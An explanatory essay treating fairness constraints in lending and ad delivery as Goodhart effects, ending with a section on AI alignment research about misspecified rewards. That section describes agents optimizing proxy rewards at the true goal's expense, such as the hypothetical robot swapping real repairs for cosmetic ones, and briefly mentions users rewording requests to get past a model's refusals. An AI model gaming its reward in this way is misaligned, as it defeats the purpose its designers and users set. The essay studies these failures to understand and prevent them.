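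To test the system, Imana and colleagues ran 36 pairs of identical advertisements and switched the system on for one copy in each pair by labelling it as a housing advertisement. They advertised a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product rather than housing, because leaving the label off a real housing advertisement would have broken Meta's rules. Each copy ran for 24 hours with a budget of $20. The audiences came from North Carolina's voter records and contained equal numbers of black and white men and women. The researchers used half of the pairs to measure race and half to measure gender, and ran each combination of subject and attribute on three different audiences.

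The system did what the settlement required. The variance by race was above 10% in all 18 cases without the system, and below 10% in all of them with it, including 15 below 5%. The variance by gender needed less correction, since it was already below 5% in 15 of 18 cases without the system. This evidence is somewhat circular. Outsiders cannot see Meta's eligible ratios, so the researchers estimated them from the average delivery of the advertisements with the system on, and those advertisements were therefore bound to come out fairly close to the target. Independently of that estimate, the test shows that the system made the racial mix much more consistent from one advertisement to another.

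With the system on, the advertisements also reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12%. Both copies had the same budget, so these figures largely reflect the same change. Imana and colleagues examined how the audience changed in each group for the hair product advertisement, which went disproportionately to black users and women without the system. Ideally, some of its showings would have moved to white users and men. In four of six comparisons, fewer people in both groups saw the advertisement. In a fifth, far fewer people in one group saw it, without a corresponding increase in the other.

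Meta has voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads, for which the settlement sets no targets. Imana and colleagues tested this extension only with the hair product ad. Black users received 43–44% of impressions when the ad carried the housing label, 55–60% with the employment or credit label, and 60–65% with no label. The variance with the employment and credit labels stayed above 10%, so the voluntary version had little effect.

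The loss of reach was avoidable. Imana and colleagues also tried splitting the $20 equally among four separate campaigns, for black women, black men, white women and white men. In the great majority of 36 comparisons, these campaigns reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, at a lower cost per person. This approach uses race and gender openly, whereas Meta designed its system not to rely on them explicitly when bidding. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* observes that if Meta's system achieves its goal, the end effect is the same as if it had used them explicitly.

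These were small campaigns for things other than housing, and the two copies of each advertisement went to different audiences and so faced different competition. The comparison also assumes that the housing label affects only the Variance Reduction System. The average loss of reach might differ for a landlord with a large budget. But the audit is strong evidence that a company can comply with a fairness measure without bringing an opportunity to more people. The official reviewer would not have noticed the added expense, because it receives no information about costs.

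### Which of these are Goodhart effects

In Manheim and Garrabrant's sense, a Goodhart effect occurs when optimization itself breaks the link between a measure and its goal. A useful test is whether optimizing the criterion a little would help the protected group and optimizing it a lot would harm the group. If even a little optimization does harm, or if the failure doesn't depend on the amount of optimization, the measure was faulty from the start. The next table applies this test to the cases above and to the delayed harm in lending.

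| Case | Closest variant | Does more optimization pressure make it worse? |
|---|---|---|
| Bank deliberately picks weak applicants | Adversarial | It depends on the bank's motives more than on the strength of the constraint |
| Bank picks applicants carelessly | None | No |
| Detention changes who counts as qualified | Causal | Not necessarily |
| Parity for groups but not their combinations | None | Not necessarily |
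| Developer keeps the model with the best test result | Regressional | Yes, as the number of models grows |
| Fairness reversal | Adversarial | Yes, if applicants can game enough and the constraint raises the threshold |
| Weaker incentive to improve | Causal | It depends on how many people are near the new threshold |
| Smaller audiences for Meta's advertisements | Causal | Unknown, since the audit only switched the system on and off |
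| Lending harm when some refused applicants would benefit on average | Extremal | Yes, after an initial benefit |
| Lending harm when no refused applicants would benefit on average | Causal | Yes, but it begins with the first extra loan |

Searching for a model that passes the fairness test is the purest example of Goodhart's law in the table. The test result is a reasonable guide to the fairness of any one model, but the more models the developer tries, the less reliable it becomes for the one selected.

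A bank that carelessly meets demographic parity by picking borrowers at random is optimizing too little. If it pursued profit harder, it would choose better borrowers, and group A would default less. The criterion is at fault because it doesn't restrict which members of a group get loans. Parity on race and gender has a similar gap when it leaves out combinations of the two. In the example, enforcing it improved black women's position but left most of the inequality in place.

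The lending models belong in two rows because the outcome depends on which applicants would be approved next. In the example with five score levels, a small fairness penalty helped group A and a larger one harmed it, which is the extremal pattern. In the example with 400 applicants, even the first extra loan did more harm than good on average, so more pressure added to the harm but did not cause the measure to fail. The mistake was assuming that raising a group's approval rate would improve its credit. Approval and good credit had been correlated mainly because banks approve people who are likely to repay.

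When a criterion causes harm only if it is optimized strongly, the designer can keep it and loosen it, as the bank does when it accepts a gap of 40 points in lending rates instead of closing it. But if the criterion leaves out something important, loosening it does not correct the omission. Meta's settlement already tolerated a variance of 10%, and the advertisements still reached fewer people. Imana and colleagues instead propose measuring how many different people in each group see an advertisement, and requiring that the total number of impressions not fall.

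## Whether long-term outcomes make a better objective

The number of people who see a housing advertisement is a better measure than the number of impressions, but the ultimate goal is for those people to find somewhere to live. Liu and colleagues apply similar reasoning to lending. If demographic parity was only a proxy for the protected group's later welfare, and a reliable model can predict how loans affect that welfare, the bank can drop the criterion and aim for welfare directly.

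### Maximizing the protected group's gain

Under their alternative, the bank chooses the lending policy for group A that raises the group's average score the most, as long as it does not give up more than a fixed amount of profit:

maximize Δμ(A), subject to maximum profit − actual profit < budget

The best policy is to lend to A's highest scorers up to the outcome-optimal rate, where the outcome curve peaks, or up to the highest rate the budget allows if that is lower. Beyond the peak, more lending no longer raises the group's average.

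In the example with five score levels, the curve peaks at 50%, compared with an unconstrained rate of 30%. Each additional loan between those two rates costs the bank half a unit on average. If group A is 5% of the population, that means ten additional loans for every 1,000 applicants, so reaching the peak costs the bank 5 units out of a profit of 505.

| Profit the bank may give up, per 1,000 applicants | Highest rate the budget allows | Rate the bank chooses | Change in A's average score |
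|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% | +14.6 |
| 2 | 38% | 38% | +15.2 |
| 5 | 50% | 50% | +16.1 |
| 42.5 | 90% | 50% | +16.1 |

The budget in the last row equals what the bank lost under full demographic parity, which lowered the group's average. Under the new objective, the bank spends less than an eighth of that budget and the average rises.

The outcome-optimal rate does not depend on the size of the group, unlike the rate under demographic parity. A larger group only makes the policy more expensive. If group A were 40% of applicants, reaching the outcome-optimal rate would cost 40 of the 365 units of profit.

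Group B does not appear in the objective, so the gap between the groups can still grow, as it does in this example. In the example with 400 applicants, the objective would lead to no additional loans, because borrowing hurts middle scorers on average. The bank would keep lending to 20% of group A and 45% of group B. That is the right answer if only A's average score matters, but not for someone who thinks equally reliable applicants are owed equal chances.

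### Fairness over many rounds

Liu and colleagues stop after one round partly because other economic changes may outweigh the bank's influence over longer periods. Researchers who want to plan further ahead usually treat lending as a Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, where an algorithm learns from the consequences of its actions. The state is the current population, described by how scores and creditworthiness are distributed in each group. The action is the bank's choice of thresholds. Together they determine how likely each possible next state is. Every round also produces a reward r, such as profit, and a fairness value g, which is higher when the gap between the groups is smaller. Gohar and colleagues give the general problem as

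maximize E[Σ r(state, action)], subject to E[Σ g(state, action)] ≥ c

where both sums run over the whole period and c is the required total.

A policy can therefore be less fair at first if it makes up for this later. Suppose a regulator caps the sum of the yearly gaps in approval rates at 80 percentage points over ten years. A bank with a gap of 10 points every year fails with a total of 100. A second bank, with gaps of 25, 20, 15, 10 and 5 points in the first five years and none afterwards, passes with a total of 75. Yet in the first three years, its applicants face a larger gap than those at the first bank.

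A single decision also cannot close some gaps, such as a difference between groups in the share of people who are creditworthy.

### Learning by trying thresholds

The bank could solve this problem in advance only if it knew how people respond to its decisions. In *Long-Term Fairness with Unknown Dynamics* (2023), Yin, Raab and colleagues assume that the bank does not know this and can learn it only by making real decisions.

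Their main algorithm, L-UCBFair, works in episodes with a fixed number of rounds. For each combination of population and thresholds, it estimates the total reward and the total fairness from that round to the end of the episode. It adds a bonus to both estimates where data are scarce, which leads it to try unfamiliar thresholds. It then favours thresholds with a high value of

estimated reward + ν × estimated fairness

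After each episode, it raises the weight ν if the estimated fairness was below the requirement and lowers ν if the estimate was above it.

Yin and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the total shortfalls in reward and in fairness grow no faster than roughly the square root of the number of episodes. With 100 times as many episodes, the limit on each total is about 10 times higher, so the limit on the average shortfall per episode is about a tenth as high. Their measure lets extra fairness in later episodes offset earlier shortfalls, even though the people who applied earlier don't benefit.

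The proof assumes that some policy meets the fairness requirement by a margin, and that rewards, fairness and changes in the population are all linear in a known set of features. Yin and colleagues used a neural network to find features for which this linearity approximately held in their experiments. The algorithm also needs complete information about the population in every round, including who is creditworthy. Because real populations may violate these assumptions, Yin and colleagues also tested R-TD3, a more flexible algorithm without guarantees. It puts little weight on the gap at the start of an episode and steadily increases that weight towards the end.

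All the tests used simulated populations, some of them fitted to a standard dataset on adults' incomes. In the fitted simulation, policies optimized only for the current round widened the gap between the two groups' qualification rates, even with a penalty for violating demographic parity. Both learning algorithms brought the groups to high qualification rates and achieved more reward in the long run. In another simulation, accepting many people at first produced a high immediate reward but made people less qualified later. L-UCBFair learned to forgo the immediate reward.

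### Learning from past decisions

Weber, Metevier and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees*, avoid live experiments by using records of earlier decisions. Their algorithm, ELF (short for "Enforcing Long-term Fairness"), looks for an accurate model that also meets a requirement such as

average later outcome in group A ≥ τ

The outcome could be people's savings rate two years after they applied for a loan, and τ could be the average under the bank's existing model. The user also picks a tolerance δ, such as 10%, and ELF returns a model that violates the requirement with probability at most δ.

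ELF first splits the records in two. It uses one part to find a promising model and the other to estimate what would have happened under that model. Suppose the old model approved 25% of a certain kind of applicant and the new one would approve 50%. Out of 100 such applicants, the 25 who got loans now save 8% of their income on average, and the 75 who were rejected save 4%. ELF doubles the weight of the approved applicants and multiplies the weight of the others by two-thirds. The average savings rate is 5% under the old model and an estimated 6% under the new one.

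ELF then checks whether the improvement could be due to chance. If the weighted outcomes have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points and there are 100 records, the 90% confidence bound is about 4.7%. This is below the old average of 5%, so ELF returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model. With 400 records the bound is about 5.4%, and the new model passes.

To use ELF, the bank has to track outcomes for the people it refused as well as for its borrowers. It must also know how likely the old model was to make each decision, and the old model must have had some chance of making every decision the new one might make. A bank that always refuses applicants below a cutoff has no evidence of what loans would do for them, so ELF could not evaluate a lower cutoff.

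Weber and colleagues tested ELF on records of young people in American foster care. The models predicted who would have a full-time job after leaving care, and were required to leave neither white nor Black youths worse off than under the old model. Across 500 trials, ELF never returned a model that violated this requirement. Competing methods that enforced static criteria such as demographic parity always violated it for Black youths. With 4,096 records, ELF returned a model 91% of the time, but with fewer than 1,000 it never did. At 1,000 records its models were 83% accurate, compared with over 90% for the competitors, and the difference shrank with more data.

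The records were real, but the delayed impact was simulated. In the main experiment, it was 0.9 times the prediction (1 for a job, 0 for no job) plus a small random amount that did not depend on the prediction. The test therefore amounted to a minimum selection rate for each group, because a new model passed if it predicted jobs for at least as large a share of each race as the old model did. The experiment is good evidence that ELF's statistics work, but it leaves out the harder case of lending, where the same decision helps some people and harms others.

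The guarantee also assumes that a decision affects a given kind of person the same way whichever model made it, and that applicants stay the same. This excludes the changes in applicants' training that Coate and Loury feared.

### Where a gap comes from

Even a bank that measures outcomes correctly may not be responsible for all of the difference between two groups. Lear and Zhang (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies*, measure long-term unfairness as the difference in how much the two groups' qualifications can be expected to improve in total. They split this difference into three parts by comparing the bank's policy with two imaginary ones. With invented numbers, the comparison might look like this:

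| | Gain in group A | Gain in group B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever gets a loan | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| People's scores change as they do under the bank's policy, but each round counts only the gain they would have made without a loan in that round | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| The bank's actual policy | 4 | 12 | 8 |

Two points of the 8-point difference would exist without any lending. Another point is a delayed effect of earlier loans, which moved people to scores from which they improve faster or slower. The remaining 5 points are the direct effect of the loans.

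Lear and Zhang connect the direct effect to a criterion called benefit fairness, which requires that people who would gain equally from a loan have the same chance of getting one. Benefit fairness removes the direct effect if the two groups are equally likely to be in a position to benefit. Otherwise, satisfying benefit fairness conflicts with removing the direct effect. In the example with five score levels, the unconstrained bank satisfies benefit fairness because the gain from a loan depends only on the score and the bank uses one threshold for everybody. Yet the direct effect is 36 points in a single round, because far more of group B's members have scores above the threshold.

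They trained lending policies in three simulated settings, with repayment rates based on data from two lenders, and compared them with three existing methods. Their policies produced the smallest differences in qualification gain. The version without benefit fairness earned about as much profit as the other methods, but adding benefit fairness tended to reduce profit. Training shrank the direct effect more than the delayed one, which is a drawback for a method meant to control long-term consequences.

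### When the bank cannot see whom it wrongly refused

L-UCBFair requires data on who is creditworthy, but a bank learns whether people are creditworthy only if it lends to them. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that a bank cannot solve it by measuring fairness among its borrowers alone. Every creditworthy borrower has a loan, so the measured gap in equal opportunity is always zero.

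The bank could instead use a model to guess which refused applicants would have repaid. For the gap in creditworthiness between groups B and A,

measured gap = true gap + (B's refusal rate × B's error) − (A's refusal rate × A's error)

The error here is the amount by which the model overestimates the share of refused applicants who would have repaid. In the example with 400 applicants, the true gap is 20 points and the bank refuses 80% of group A. If the model overestimates that share by 20 points for group A and is right for group B, the measured gap falls by 16 points (80% of 20), to 4. An algorithm that minimizes the measured gap can exploit such errors without changing the true gap, which is another Goodhart effect.

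Their algorithm, SELLF, tries to keep the measured gap and its possible error each below half of the permitted limit. It estimates the error by giving more weight to accepted applicants who resemble the refused ones. It also penalizes policies under which the refused applicants have little in common with anyone accepted before, so it sometimes accepts risky applicants to learn about them.

Valdrighi and colleagues tested SELLF in simulations that started from American credit scores, the COMPAS records and a Brazilian school exam. They limited the gap to 5 points, measuring it by equal opportunity in lending, by the accuracy of decisions in bail, and by the share of students who pass in school admissions. Each decision-maker started with 1,000 units of resources.

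| Algorithm | Lending: gap, resources | Bail: gap, resources | School: gap, resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizes reward only | 38 points, 1,625 | 9 points, 999 | 15 points, 1,220 |
| Fairness method that sees outcomes only for accepted people | 37 points, 1,627 | 6 points, 839 | 14 points, 1,203 |
| Same method with everyone's outcomes | 5 points, 1,157 | 8 points, 920 | 12 points, 1,069 |
| SELLF | 3 points, 1,246 | 5 points, 991 | 12 points, 1,132 |

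In lending, the ordinary fairness method did no better than seeking profit alone, because the gap it was meant to reduce always appeared to be zero. SELLF matched or beat a method that had information no real bank could have. In the school simulation, where students' starting points mattered more than the decisions, no algorithm met the limit.

### The new objective is also a proxy

In *The Long Arc of Fairness*, Schwöbel and Remmers (2022) distinguish a policy's ethical goal, the formal version of that goal, and the model that predicts the policy's effects. In their reading of Liu and colleagues, the goal is the disadvantaged group's long-term well-being, and the average credit score is a proxy for it. Replacing approval rates with credit scores brings the measure closer to the goal, but the average score can still fail to reflect the group's well-being.

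Raising A's lending rate from 30% to 50% adds 200 loans for every 1,000 people in the group. Of the new borrowers, 140 gain 75 points each and 60 lose 150, so the group's average score rises by 1.5 points. If a default actually does three times as much harm as a repaid loan does good, instead of twice as much, the extra lending makes the group worse off and the best rate is 30%. Credit scores can't be used to determine which ratio is right, because lenders use them to predict repayment and they don't measure how people's lives are going.

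Optimization could make this worse. A bank that could also set loan sizes might raise scores by making tiny loans to people who have no use for them and will easily repay. The savings rate in Weber and colleagues' example has a similar flaw, since a borrower who puts all her money into a growing business saves nothing. Lear and Zhang's simulations cube people's scores before measuring improvement, because progress is harder at higher levels. A step from 5 to 6 therefore counts 13 times as much as a step from 1 to 2, and a policy can do well by this measure while doing little for the people with the lowest scores.

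None of this means that the bank should go back to approval rates. On the proxy view, a measure closer to the goal should do better. Income and well-being, which some loan studies measured, are closer to it than credit scores are. Most of Liu and colleagues' results also hold for a more general measure of well-being than credit scores. Narayanan's doubt about fixing any formula in advance would still apply.

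Writing down a formal objective can also improve the goal. Schwöbel and Remmers discuss quotas for women on European company boards, which in Norway require at least 40%. One official aim was balanced representation, which looks like demographic parity. But if a country must enforce the quota forever because women never get the same chance to qualify, it has met the target without removing the disadvantage. They conclude that another official aim, improving women's ability to compete, describes the purpose better. Parity would then result from meeting that aim and should last after the quota ends.

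### Experiments on people

Optimizing long-term outcomes requires either knowing how decisions change people or finding out by trial and error. According to *Designing Long term Group Fair Policies in Dynamical Systems*, most reinforcement-learning methods for long-term fairness assume that these effects are unknown and learn through repeated online training. This is harmless in a simulation, but outside one, each trial decides whether a real person gets a loan, a job or a prison sentence. In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, Valdrighi and colleagues mention the ethical problem of deciding bail by a coin flip.

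*Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* (2016) warns that tolerating unfairness during learning "may badly mistreat the training population", especially if learning takes a long time. It allows an algorithm to prefer one action to another only if the preferred action's true long-term reward is at least as high. This rules out methods, such as L-UCBFair, that rate actions optimistically when little is known about them. *Algorithms for Fairness in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) offers a compromise for demographic parity. Its algorithm starts with a policy based on cautious assumptions, explores, and then commits to a policy based on what it has learned. With high probability, the gap in approval rates between groups stays within a tolerance throughout, but people can still receive loans that harm them.

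Learning could also take too long to be practical. In one of Yin and colleagues' simulations, an episode lasted 100 rounds. If a round of lending took a month, a single episode would take more than eight years, and the algorithm needs many episodes. The simulation could start each episode with a new population, while a bank has to continue with the population its earlier decisions have shaped.

None of the papers proposing these methods reports a trial on real applicants. *Survey on Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reported that work on long-term effects relied solely on simulations with known parameters. The newer algorithms have also been tested only in simulation. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that no one can truly validate their approach without using it on real people, which they call "practically and ethically fraught".

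A more cautious trial would be possible in lending. Random approvals near the cutoff, as in the South African experiment, produce the kind of data that ELF needs if the lender records each applicant's chance of approval. Such data would support only a modest reduction in the cutoff, but the outcome-based policy in the example with five score levels requires no more than that. Bail is a harder case because a random decision could jail someone who would have gone free or release someone who goes on to hurt another person.

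### Waiting for the results

A regulator can check a bank's approval rates every month, but has to wait years to find out what happened to its borrowers. Suppose the bank receives 10,000 applications a year from group A, raises its lending rate from 30% to 50%, and measures welfare five years after each loan. By the time it has results for the first borrowers, it will have made 10,000 additional loans, and 3,000 of them will end in default. If the bank underestimated how much a default harms a borrower, all 3,000 of those borrowers will be harmed more than it expected.

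The results may also be out of date when they arrive. Weber and colleagues note that ELF's guarantee holds only if the world has not changed since the bank collected its data, which is less plausible the longer an outcome takes to observe. After a recession or a change in the law, a bank may learn little about new loans from five-year-old ones.

The bank could look for trouble earlier by tracking missed payments, which are another proxy. Weerts and colleagues' distinction between a diagnostic and a constraint suggests how to use them. A sudden rise in missed payments is a good reason to stop lending and investigate, as long as the bank does not choose its policy to minimize them. Otherwise, it can keep the number low by refusing the people the policy was supposed to help.

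## Whether the lessons carry over to AI alignment

Alignment researchers also worry about systems that improve a metric without serving its purpose, including systems far more capable than a credit model. Whether they could learn from work on fairness depends on how similar the two problems are. They might be able to, even if few have tried.

### What reached alignment researchers

In the late 2010s, people who worried about the effects of AI tended to focus on either existing systems or future superhuman ones. The researcher Kate Crawford wrote in the *New York Times* in 2016 that warnings about superhuman machines distracted from the sexism and racism in existing algorithms. In *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2018) tried to reconcile the two groups by arguing that both could support technical research useful for any kind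 of AI. His example was *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and others about preventing unintended harm.

Baum's paper mentions discrimination for another reason, which is to get more AI researchers to care about the effects of their work. He thought it would be easier to interest them in a present problem like discrimination than in a speculative one, and that their concern might then last until more advanced systems arrived. In this plan, fairness brings people into the field but doesn't teach them anything technical about objectives.

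Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, also call the division a mistake. They list algorithmic bias among the short-term issues and argue that the research directions, policies and collaborations people choose now could affect long-term outcomes.

Of the three papers, Prunkl and Whittlestone's *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020) comes closest to discussing delayed impact. They point out that "near-term" and "long-term" mix up four things: how advanced a system is, how far ahead its effects lie, how certain those effects are and how extreme they are. A simple system can have effects that last for generations. They ask how injustices from today's algorithms could have irreversible consequences for inequality, whereas Baum had thought it possible that present cases of racial bias would matter little in the long run. Coate and Loury's model of training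 is relevant to this disagreement because it describes a self-sustaining gap between groups. But Prunkl and Whittlestone only raise the question, and none of the three papers makes an argument about fairness criteria. All three give the camps reasons to talk to each other, but that is not evidence that either camp had learned from the other.

Citations are a more direct check on whether this work reached alignment research. Two of the main theoretical papers on misspecified rewards, *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) and *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023), do not cite Liu and colleagues' work on delayed impact, which found that a fairness constraint can hurt the group it protects. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* does cite Thomas and Uminsky's paper on metrics and another called *Measurement and Fairness*, as part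 of a literature that traces harm to shallow measurement of complex values.

Two bibliographies are a small sample, and people can learn from work they never cite. Hadfield-Menell's earlier paper with Hadfield classed fairness among the alignment problems, so he, at least, knew of the connection.

### A thesis that treats them as one problem

Raab (2024), in *Machine Learning and the Multiagent Alignment Problem*, does join the two subjects, and cites Liu and colleagues. Raab, who also worked on the learning algorithm L-UCBFair, writes both kinds of intervention in the same form:

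minimize L(θ, D), subject to V(θ, D) ≤ ε

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, D for the population or data it faces, L for its loss and ε for the permitted violation. In fairness work, V measures the gap between groups. For a language model, V can come from a second model trained on human-labelled examples to recognize unacceptable answers. In both cases, the designer usually assumes that D will not change. Raab calls such constraints "present normative" because they set a standard for the present population only.

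One of the thesis's simulations shows what can happen when D changes. Its borrowers copy whatever seems to work for others in their group. If a share s of a group is qualified, the share in the next round is

s′ = sQ / (sQ + (1 − s)N)

where Q and N are the average payoffs of being qualified and unqualified. A qualified borrower gets 1 with a loan and 0.5 without one. An unqualified borrower gets 5.5 with a loan and only 0.1 without.

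Suppose that 40% of a group is qualified, and that the bank approves 80% of the qualified members and 10% of the others. Then Q is 0.9 and N is 0.64, so the qualified share rises to 48%. If demographic parity leads the bank to approve 90% of the qualified members and 30% of the others instead, N rises to 1.72 and the qualified share falls to 27%. The bank must then relax its standard further to keep approval rates equal. In Raab's simulation, parity moved one group towards almost everyone being qualified and the other towards almost no one, although the groups had differed only in their starting points. With no constraint, the groups' qualification rates became equal.

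The mechanism is essentially Coate and Loury's, and the result depends heavily on the payoffs, under which an unqualified borrower with a loan does far better than anyone else. Raab adds the suggestion that a learned constraint on a language model could fail in a similar way. This is plausible, because if a company trains a model to refuse dangerous requests, some users will reword their requests until one gets through, and the refusal rate the company measured beforehand will no longer apply. But the thesis's simulations are about lending and recommendation, so they don't test this.

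The recommendation example has no fairness constraint. A video service can satisfy two groups of users to degrees x and y, with x² + y² = 1, and people leave if they aren't satisfied enough. Suppose it starts at 0.75 for the first group and 0.66 for the second. With the participation curve in the thesis, 93% of the first group and 70% of the second use the service. If the service makes the best choice for its current users at each step, it first shifts towards the first group, to 0.80 and 0.60, and the second group's participation drops to 40%. After one more adjustment, it falls below 1%. Total satisfaction among users ends up at about 1.0, compared with 1.16 at the start and 1.2 if the service had treated the groups equally.

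### When leaving something out is ruinous

Fairness research suggests that a flawed objective can do harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell go further and prove that, under certain conditions, the harm from an objective that leaves things out has no limit.

In their model, the state of the world has L attributes that a person cares about, and more of each is better. Resources are limited, so at some point more of one means less of another. The person gives a machine an objective that includes only some of the attributes, and the machine improves the world by that objective for as long as it can. If it settles on a final state, every omitted attribute will be at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the machine could still trade some of an omitted attribute for more of an included one.

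Their example is a system that recommends content, whose designer values advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Total value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The objective mentions only revenue and engagement. With invented starting values, and assuming that nothing can fall below zero, the system might go through these states:

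| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Objective | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The incomplete objective is a good guide early in optimization, because revenue and engagement are scarce then and diversity and well-being are plentiful, but it becomes a bad guide later.

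The theorem gives two conditions under which the loss can be arbitrarily large. First, for every level of utility u, the set of feasible states worth at least u must be compact. Loosely, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than u. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. If both conditions hold, optimizing any fixed objective that leaves out an attribute eventually takes utility below u, whichever attributes the objective includes and however the machine optimizes it.

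The lending model fails the second condition. In the example with five score levels, lending to everyone would lower group A's average score by 13.9 points. Lending only to the people whom loans hurt on average, those with a 50% or 30% chance of repaying, could lower it by no more than 30 points. The harm is limited because selection rates cannot exceed 100% and each person gets at most one loan.

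The weaker result, that omitted attributes fall to their minimum, doesn't hold in the lending model either. Under full demographic parity, with group A at 5% of the population, the group's average falls by 5.6 points and then stays there, because the bank gains nothing from hurting group A further once the approval rates are equal. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, a machine can always sacrifice what people value to get more of what it is counting. A bank usually cannot profit from a borrower's ruin, although a lender that also set fees, interest rates and loan sizes would have more ways to do so.

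A version of their problem does appear when someone tries to fix the objective. They suggest forbidding the machine to change the attributes that its objective omits, a remedy alignment researchers call impact minimization. Suppose a regulator tells the bank that its fairness policy must not leave group A's average lower than it would be without the policy. The bank can then lend to no more than 54% of the group. If the fairness penalty λ is 0.3, the bank will reduce the remaining gap by cutting group B's lending rate from 90% to 60%, which lowers that group's average gain by 12.4 points. The rule protects group A's average, which the regulator had thought of, but the loss moves to group B's average, which the rule doesn't cover.

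Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's other remedy is to keep changing the objective. At each step, the person chooses the attributes that currently matter most relative to the resources they use. In the recommendation example, the person has the machine optimize revenue and engagement until all four values are equal, then stops it. The person must see the whole state of the world, including the attributes that are hard to measure, and the machine must not change it faster than people can react. The machine must also be efficient, meaning that it gives up an omitted attribute only when this helps its objective. Without that assumption, the only safe instruction is to switch the machine off immediately.

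Lending meets the last assumption fairly well, but feedback is slow because a bank may wait years to learn how its borrowers are doing. Some AI systems act much faster, but researchers can often test a copy of the system before release, which a bank cannot do with its applicants.

### Rising, then falling

The total value in the recommendation example rises and then falls. Karwowski and colleagues measured how often this happens in reinforcement learning. They generated small artificial worlds, such as grids that an agent crosses to reach an exit. For each world they drew two random reward functions, treated one as the true goal, and made ten proxies by blending in more and more of the other. They trained agents on the proxies under increasing optimization pressure, from nearly random behaviour to the behaviour that scores highest on the proxy.

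In 19.3% of their experiments, the true reward was lower at full optimization pressure than at some earlier point. This figure depends on the worlds and rewards they sampled, so it isn't an estimate for real systems. Still, optimizing a wrong reward in these experiments often caused no such drop, even at full pressure.

Their explanation is geometric. Suppose a robot has 3 hours for repairs. A real repair takes 2 hours and a cosmetic one takes 1, and it can do fractions of either. Its reward counts both equally, but only the real ones matter. While it has time to spare, the robot does more of both, until it is doing one of each. From then on, it can only increase its reward by replacing real repairs with cosmetic ones, two for each real one. It ends with three cosmetic repairs and no real ones. The reward rises from 0 to 2 to 3, while the true value rises from 0 to 1 and then falls back to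 0.

In general, an agent that starts in the middle of its range of options can improve the proxy and the goal together if they point in broadly similar directions. When it reaches a limit, it has to turn and follow the boundary, and the new direction may lead away from the goal. Each further limit forces another turn, with the same risk. Every turn also slows the agent's progress on the proxy.

The slowdown provides a warning, and Karwowski and colleagues use it to decide when to stop training. If the angle between the proxy and the goal is at most θ, the designer should stop as soon as

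gain in proxy reward per unit of change in behaviour < sin(θ) × size of the proxy reward

For the robot, the angle is 45 degrees and the right-hand side equals 1. Its reward rises by 1.41 per unit at first and by 0.45 after it runs out of time, so the rule stops it at one repair of each kind, which is the best point it reaches.

In the experiments, the rule prevented every fall in true reward, but it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The rule has to stop training early enough to be safe for every goal within the angle, and most of those goals would have gained from more training. If cosmetic repairs mattered as much as real ones, stopping the robot early would lose a third of what it could have achieved. The guarantee also does not hold if the designer underestimates the angle.

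The fairness penalty in the lending example produced the same rise and fall in group A's average score. A regulator could not predict the fall from the gap between approval rates, but could predict it from the bank's costs. If λ is 0.15 and group A is 5% of the population, closing the gap by one percentage point reduces the bank's penalty by 1.5 units for every 1,000 applicants. It also costs the bank 0.25 units of profit while the bank is lending to people with a 70% chance of repaying, then 0.75, then 1.25. A regulator who told the bank to stop once its net gain fell below 1 unit per point would stop it at a lending rate of 50%, where group A's average score is highest.

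The bank's costs jump where the harm begins because both depend on the chance of repayment. But the regulator would need to know something about borrowers' interests to pick 1 unit as the threshold. In the example with 400 applicants, no threshold would have worked, because the harm began with the first extra loan. Early stopping helps only if optimizing the proxy initially improves the outcome it stands for.

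The two literatures differ on the effect of short-sightedness. Karwowski and colleagues found that the effect was less severe for short-sighted agents, which care mostly about immediate reward. In the work of Raab and of Yin and colleagues, short-sightedness causes the trouble, because the bank ignores how its decisions change the population. The findings are compatible, because looking further ahead helps a system that has the right goal but gives a system with the wrong one more opportunities to pursue it. Someone who took only the advice to plan further ahead from fairness research, and applied it to an AI system with a flawed reward, could make things worse.

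### Rare errors and predictable ones

A different line of theory concerns picking the best of many options by an imperfect score. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, show that the result depends on how often the score is wildly wrong. If the true goal is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the errors are exponentially distributed with a mean of 0.2, then stricter selection raises the expected goal to about 0.81, after which further selection neither raises nor lowers it.

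With more frequent extreme errors, selection can backfire. For such cases they suggest a rough limit. If ρ is the correlation between score and goal, it may be counterproductive to select a smaller fraction than

√(1/ρ² − 1)

By this formula, selecting more strictly than the top half is unsafe even when the correlation is 0.9. Developers sometimes have a language model write 100 answers and keep the one that a scoring model rates highest, which amounts to selecting the top 1%. If the scoring model's errors were of this kind, that selection would require a correlation of about 0.99995 to be safe.

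It also matters whether the errors are related to the goal. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's model where the largest errors accompany low values of the goal, the expected value of the goal falls faster when extreme errors are rarer. Raising the required score tenfold divides that expected value by about 100 under one setting of the model, and by about 1,000 under a setting that makes extreme errors less common. So a developer cannot judge the danger just from how often a score is badly wrong.

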